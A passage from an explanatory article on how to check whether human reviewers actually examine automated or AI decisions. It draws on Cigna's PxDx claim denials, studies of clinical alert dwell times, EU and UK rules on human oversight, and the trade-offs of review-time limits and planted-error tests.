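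The 1.2-second average is less informative about any single claim. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds spends 0.2 seconds on each, so slower work elsewhere must have raised the average. When a doctor signs a batch, there is also no separate time for each claim. ProPublica does not explain how Cigna calculated the figure.

The figure also doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since the software may have applied Cigna's list correctly. One patient, himself a doctor, kept appealing the denial of a $350 vitamin D test until an independent reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so most mistakes would probably never have been discovered.

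It would also be unfair to call the doctors inattentive because of this figure, since the system apparently gave them nothing to examine. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. If he is right, even a conscientious doctor could not have noticed a patient who was an exception to the list. Checking a log of which patient files the doctors opened would test his account more directly than measuring their times does.

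### How long clinicians look at computer alerts

Hospitals were studying quick dismissals before insurers began arguing about them. Hospital software interrupts doctors with pop-up alerts, and *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to evaluate an alert by how long it stays open.

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) applied this measure to 1.2 million alerts seen by 3,796 clinicians at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 12 words in three seconds. Clinicians kept patient-safety alerts open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for other kinds. They may have been sensibly prioritising safety alerts, but those alerts were also rarer and more likely to require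 a typed reply, which could explain the longer times.

The study also followed a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, which asked clinicians to choose or type a response. They took a median of ten seconds in the first two months and six seconds from the third month on. The researchers could not tell whether clinicians had learned where to click or had stopped reading, and had no data on whether longer viewing led to better care.

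A quick dismissal may be correct. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed. Many alerts were false alarms, partly because the software did not use relevant facts about the patient.

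Override rates are a poor measure of inattention. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one included a way to measure "alert fatigue", the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many. That review used the number of alerts, which describes the software more than the doctor. Ray and colleagues argue that similar override rates for every type of alert would suggest fatigue more strongly than rates that vary by type. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires someone to judge which responses were appropriate.

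*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, advises managers to combine response times with the reasons for overrides and what happened to patients afterwards. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department in Korea, suggests using eye trackers to measure whether doctors paid attention, though people can look at something without taking it in.

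Some recent AI deployments, including the German breast-screening programme and the bookkeeping system, have also logged review times. But the published reading times don't show whether reviewers opened an earlier scan, and the bookkeeping profile doesn't show whether reviewers opened the original invoice.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Article 14 does not require proof that an overseer understood a particular output, and it does not name review times, override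 rates or test cases as evidence.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The listed areas include risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but this probably would not cover a tool like PxDx, which decides claims.

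European data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should record how much people were involved and at what stage, but the guidelines set no minimum review time.

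The UK's Information Commissioner's Office went further in a 2019 article on meaningful human review, which called for organisations to analyse how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject an AI's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may legally count as fully automated. The article does not say what override rate would be acceptable.

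American officials have treated very short reviews as suspicious. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that spending only seconds on a claim warranted at least an investigation. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly.

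### A time limit applied to 1,000 reviews

Suppose an employer flags every review that takes less than a set time. Of 1,000 reviews, 200 are inattentive. The limit flags 80% of these, but also 25% of the attentive ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Attentive | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The limit flags 360 reviews, of which 160 (44%) are inattentive. A manager who disciplined people for flagged reviews would be wrong more often than right. If only 50 of the 1,000 reviews were inattentive, the same limit would flag about 278, and only 14% of those would be inattentive.

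The flags are much more useful for choosing which reviews to repeat. A second reviewer who repeated all 360 flagged reviews would redo 160 of the 200 inattentive ones, compared with about 72 if she picked 360 at random. Most of those 160 would still have ended in the right verdict. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, about eight of the 160 outputs would contain an error.

Collecting more data on each person would not necessarily make the flags fairer, because an expert who reads quickly may be flagged every day for years while reviewing attentively. The employer also needs an independent test of attention to learn that the limit catches 80% of inattentive reviews and wrongly flags 25% of attentive ones.

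### Scoring reviewers on planted errors

Planted errors are a more direct test than a time limit. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether they report the weapons.

The main drawback is that each person sees few planted errors. Suppose an employer plants 20 errors among a reviewer's 1,000 cases and she catches 14, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so she could be mediocre or very good. Narrowing it to about five points either way would take roughly 320 planted errors, or 16,000 cases at the same planting rate. A department of 16 similar reviewers would see 320 errors by the time each had reviewed 1,000 cases, so the employer can measure how well a team detects mistakes long before it can fairly rank the team's members.

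Planted errors also have drawbacks that a time log doesn't. A specialist has to write errors that resemble the AI's own, and reviewers spend time on cases that help nobody. The software must remove every planted error that a reviewer misses, because a false blood-test result left in a patient's chart could cause harm. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may also become more careful than usual or start rejecting sound outputs to be safe.

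The two methods work best together. The time limit can flag real reviews for a second look, while planted errors can be used to estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss and to check whether the limit flags the right reviews.

### How people adapt to being measured

Reviewers who know about a time limit can wait before clicking. Suppose that, among those who would have been flagged in the example, half of the attentive and half of the inattentive reviewers do this. The limit now flags 180 reviews, of which 80 are inattentive. The inattentive share is still 44%, so the flags look as reliable as before, but the limit now misses 120 of the 200 inattentive reviews instead of 40. The employer sees half as many flags and may conclude that people are reviewing more carefully.

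Recording whether people open the source data gives them a similar incentive to open files without reading them. Some may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, as some students in the spacecraft simulation seem to have done.

Requiring more clicks has an uncertain effect too. In the Duke study, clinicians took a median of 7.1 seconds on inpatient alerts that required a typed or selected reply, and just over two seconds on those they could close with one click. The researchers recommend extra steps for critical alerts because the steps may make clinicians think for longer, but choosing from a menu takes time even for someone who hasn't read the alert.

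Employers who reward speed create the opposite problem. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. PNHP, an American doctors' group, republished an account of one Cigna reviewer, Day, who checked nurses' recommendations to deny coverage. Day said the files increasingly contained errors that could have led to wrongful denials. She read guidelines, studies and patients' records before deciding, so she cleared fewer cases than many of her peers and would have looked like one of the weaker reviewers if judged by speed alone.

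Planted errors are harder to game, since the surest way to find one is to check the work. But reviewers can learn to recognise the style of whoever writes the errors, or warn one another when one appears. Employers can make this harder by varying the errors and basing some on mistakes the AI has made.

### Privacy and the case for audit

Time logs already exist in most workplaces, but staff may reasonably object when an employer uses them for a new purpose, such as deciding whom to dismiss. Gaze recordings are more intrusive because they can reveal things unrelated to the work. For example, they can help to detect dyslexia, even though they barely predict comprehension. A reviewer who depends on the employer for her income may also find it hard to refuse tracking, so her consent is weak justification for it.

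EU law restricts some of these methods. According to Legal 500, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, with limited exceptions. A system that infers boredom or anxiety from someone's face could break this ban, but the Act doesn't count physical states such as fatigue as emotions. It is less clear whether the ban covers systems that infer confusion from eye movements. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), AI used for employee monitoring or performance evaluation is high-risk, so an employer that used AI to score its overseers would also need people to oversee that system. A fixed time limit set by a manager would probably not count as AI.

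The people affected by a decision also have a strong interest in audit. Patients who received a letter signed by a Cigna doctor had little chance of finding out how much the doctor had checked. Three patients lost the part of their court case that challenged PxDx because they had no evidence of how Cigna had processed their claims. Without records of human review, nobody could check whether an organisation had carried out the review it promised.

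Auditors can often begin with records that reveal little about individual staff. They can compare the number of cases with the hours available, check whether reviewers could see the source data, and plant errors to measure how many the whole team catches. Gaube and colleagues list time and resources among the organisational factors that determine whether oversight works, and warn that poor design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Team figures won't reveal one person who skims in an otherwise careful department. If serious mistakes keep appearing in second reviews of the team's work, the employer has better grounds for looking at individual records. Reviewers should be able to see their own records and explain any unusual times.
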